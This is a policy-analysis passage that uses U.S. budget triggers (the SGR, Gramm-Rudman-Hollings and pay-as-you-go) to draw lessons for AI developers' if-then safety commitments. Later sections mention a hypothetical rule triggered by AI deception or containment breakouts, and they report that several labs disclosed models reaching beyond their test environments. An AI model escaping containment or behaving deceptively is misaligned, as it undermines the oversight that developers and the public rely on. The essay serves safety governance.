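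Congress also offset most of the cost of postponing the cuts. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *SGR Continues to Slow Health Care Cost Growth* (2014) calculates that lawmakers had matched 132 of the previous 135 months of postponement with savings elsewhere, mostly in health care, totaling $165 billion through 2025. The group campaigns for lower deficits and acknowledges that a few of the savings were accounting gimmicks, but its figure is close to the nearly $170 billion that House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *H.R. 2, Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015 (MACRA)* gives as the cost of the postponements. Congress largely stopped requiring such offsets when it repealed the formula. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 2, Medicare Access and CHIP Reauthorization Act of 2015* (2015) estimated that repeal would add $141 billion to deficits over 11 years.

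An AI commitment could require a developer that sets aside a safeguard to adopt a substitute that gives similar protection, just as Congress usually had to find other savings. For example, if a new classifier isn't ready, the company could release the model only to vetted customers until it is.

### The automatic cuts of Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

The SGR cut other people's pay, whereas in the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985 Congress and the President tried to restrain themselves, which is closer to what an AI developer does. The act, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its main sponsors, set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in fiscal year 1991. If the forecast deficit was too high, the President had to cancel spending across the board, with half the cuts coming from defence. From 1987 the act allowed an excess of up to $10 billion in most years.

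Nobody was supposed to want these cuts. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) quotes Senator Phil Gramm as saying, "It was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester" (the automatic cut). He wanted the threat to force a compromise. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act* records what happened, in billions of dollars:

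| Fiscal year | Deficit target | Cuts ordered | Outcome | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | 11.7 | Took full effect | 221.2 |
| 1987 | 144 | None | New laws brought the forecast below the trigger | About 149 |
| 1988 | 144 (originally 108) | 20.0 | Replaced by a budget deal after two months | 155.1 |
| 1989 | 136 (originally 72) | None | Forecast was 0.5 below the trigger | About 153 |
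| 1990 | 100 (originally 36) | 16.1 | Congress reduced them to 4.55 | 220.4 |
| 1991 | 64 (originally 0) | More than 80 | Congress cancelled them and replaced the targets | Not applicable |

The cuts of 1986 are the best evidence that a self-imposed burden can last. That July the Supreme Court struck down the trigger for them, because it gave executive power to an official whom Congress could remove. Congress could have let the cuts lapse but passed a law to keep them. They were fairly small, at 4.9% for defence and 4.3% for other programmes, because the act capped them for the first year.

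Larger cuts did not take effect. On 29 September 1987, three weeks before the next order was due, a new law raised the 1988 deficit target by $36 billion. The White House budget office's final forecast was a deficit of $164 billion, which required cuts of $20 billion instead of the $56 billion required under the old target. By 1990 the act required cutting the affected programmes by about a third, and Congress cancelled the order.

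However, the cancelled cuts had some of the effect Gramm wanted. The deal that replaced the 1988 cuts saved about $34 billion that year, more than the cuts themselves would have. The 1990 deal aimed to save about $500 billion over five years. Mitchell (1990), in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, credited the act with slowing the growth of inflation-adjusted federal spending from 4% a year in the early 1980s to 1.4%. He was arguing for keeping the act, and growth might have slowed without it. But a trigger can evidently be useful even if it rarely fires, as long as people think it might.

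The act also shows that defining a trigger clearly doesn't guarantee that it will be measured honestly. Everyone knew what a deficit was, but the trigger depended on a forecast, which the President's own budget office made from 1987. For much of the act's life, the forecast also relied on economic assumptions fixed in August. To lower one year's deficit, agencies could delay payments until after the forecast period, and the government could sell assets. The forecast for 1989 was half a billion dollars under the trigger, but the actual deficit was about $7 billion over it. The miss in 1990 was far larger, though part of it came from the unexpected cost of rescuing failed savings banks.

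In 1990 Congress stopped promising a specific deficit level and instead limited its own new spending and tax laws. A recession could no longer trigger spending cuts, and over the next decade only two tiny cuts occurred, both for 1991 and by accident. An AI developer would likewise do better to promise actions it controls, such as testing a model and protecting its weights, than to promise a level of overall risk that also depends on its rivals.

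Even a promise about one's own actions fails if it is easy to break. In 2000 Congress wrote exceptions to the pay-as-you-go rule into new laws to avoid cuts of $6.8 billion and $10.5 billion, and in 2002 it reset the balance to zero. It revived the rule in 2010. Since then, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026), no President has had to order a cut, although Congress has passed many laws that increased the deficit. Up to 2025, 82 laws exempted some or all of their own effects. Five others erased the accumulated balance, and the most recent of these removed $2.6 trillion from the five-year account.

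### What this changes for AI

These rules support the prediction that when a trigger requires something painful, the pressure will be to do less. A developer can also weaken its commitment more easily than Congress could. So EB's most comforting lesson, that someone will usually step in when the trigger fails, does not apply to AI. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 went further than its rule required, but a rule should not be designed to rely on such decisions.

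By contrast, the lesson that a response should be limited and ready in advance is stronger for AI. Burdens survived when they were moderate and lawmakers knew roughly how large they would be, and collapsed when they had grown far beyond what anyone had agreed to. A developer that repeatedly postpones a safeguard could face the same problem, because each new model may need another safeguard on top of the missing one, which would lengthen the delay required to catch up.

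GAO's *Mandatory Spending* (2006) distinguishes "hard" triggers, which take effect automatically unless someone overrides them, from "soft" ones, which require a report, a plan or a formal decision. Many of the budget experts GAO consulted expected lawmakers to circumvent or ignore triggers, though GAO still thought them worth considering. Soft triggers impose less, so people have less reason to evade them, but they may achieve nothing. The fiscal record suggests using hard triggers for burdens a company can tolerate, such as extra logging or a short delay. For a long pause, a soft trigger could at least require the company to vote on whether to pause by a fixed date and publish its reasons.

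### Whether AI moves too fast for a preset rule

Some people will object that any rule written today will be obsolete before it applies, because models outgrow tests within months and safeguards that seemed sufficient two years ago may no longer be. The history of Gramm-Rudman-Hollings partly supports this objection. Congress had to rewrite the law's six-year schedule after less than two years, and budget policy changes much more slowly than AI.

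The reply is that AI advances too fast for governments to begin deliberating once the danger is visible. The newsletter Transformer warned in 2024 that governments may be too late if they wait for a model to cross a threshold and then take another 24 months to legislate. At the four-month doubling time on METR's original plot, models' time horizons would grow 64-fold in those two years. A 12-hour horizon would become 768 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. At the slower 2019–2025 pace of one doubling about every seven months, it would reach about 130 hours. Two years is a reasonable estimate, since New York's legislature passed its AI safety law in June 2025 and developers' duties under it don't begin until January 2027.

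Transformer nevertheless argued that writing particular if-then commitments into law was premature, because nobody knew enough about which capabilities to look for or how to test for them. It called for governments to require companies to write and keep commitments, and to offer guidance on the content.

Each argument is right about a different part of a rule. A test or numerical threshold can become useless within a year, but provisions for who decides, how long they have, and what happens if they don't decide will last much longer. A law could therefore let an expert body update the tests every six months, and require a developer to apply its strongest available safeguards if nobody has settled within 30 days whether a model has crossed the threshold. EB's response can start without a new vote, which is more valuable for AI because AI changes quickly. AI rules should not copy EB's practice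 of keeping the same percentages for more than thirty years.

### What a rule from 2020 would require now

When a rule is rewritten often enough to keep up, each revision may accept a little more risk than the last. To counter this, the 2025 proposal *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks developers to act as if they had written commitments a few years earlier, and to do what those commitments would have required.

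It describes a hypothetical rule from 2020 under which developers pause if an AI shows what looks like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or acts as an agent to some degree. It argues that by 2025 models had done or nearly done all of these. It concludes that companies should stop until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have fully put them in place. They should do so even if it is unclear whether a model has really met a condition, it argues, because the time to stop is when a system looks potentially dangerous.

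By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, which goes further than a toy example. Under the imagined rule's containment trigger, all three would have to stop development. The length of the pause would depend on what "agree" means. If every safety researcher had to approve the safeguards, one dissenter could prolong the pause indefinitely, but if each company chose the researchers, it might be over in a week. In the White House accord, the companies promised only minimum internal standards, and they may keep working in the meantime.

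The gap between the two responses has two possible explanations. Researchers may have learned that such incidents are less dangerous than they would have seemed in 2020, for instance because a badly configured test left a way out. Or everyone may have got used to them. A developer that believes the first explanation should be able to point to the evidence that changed its mind.

Hindsight makes the exercise less fair than it looks, because someone who chooses triggers in 2025 already knows which ones models have met. A person writing them in 2020 might have chosen others, such as the ability to write a working computer program, that would have stopped development over something most people now consider harmless. Commitments that companies published avoid this problem because nobody has to invent them afterward. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 would probably have required protection against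 theft by hostile states, or a pause, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. In November 2026 the company declared that it had met a similar threshold, and its current policy only recommends that level of protection to the industry. The comparison isn't exact, since the company based its declaration on a forecast and the old policy's escape clause might have applied.

The SGR suggests that such a rule would fail if developers treated it as binding. Congress similarly kept calculating doctors' fees as if it had never overridden the formula, and the resulting cut was so large that nobody would carry it out. A demand to make up for several years of missing safeguards at once would probably go unmet too. The old rule would be more useful as a soft trigger. Whenever a developer revises its policy, it could publish what the previous version would have required for its current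 models and explain each difference.
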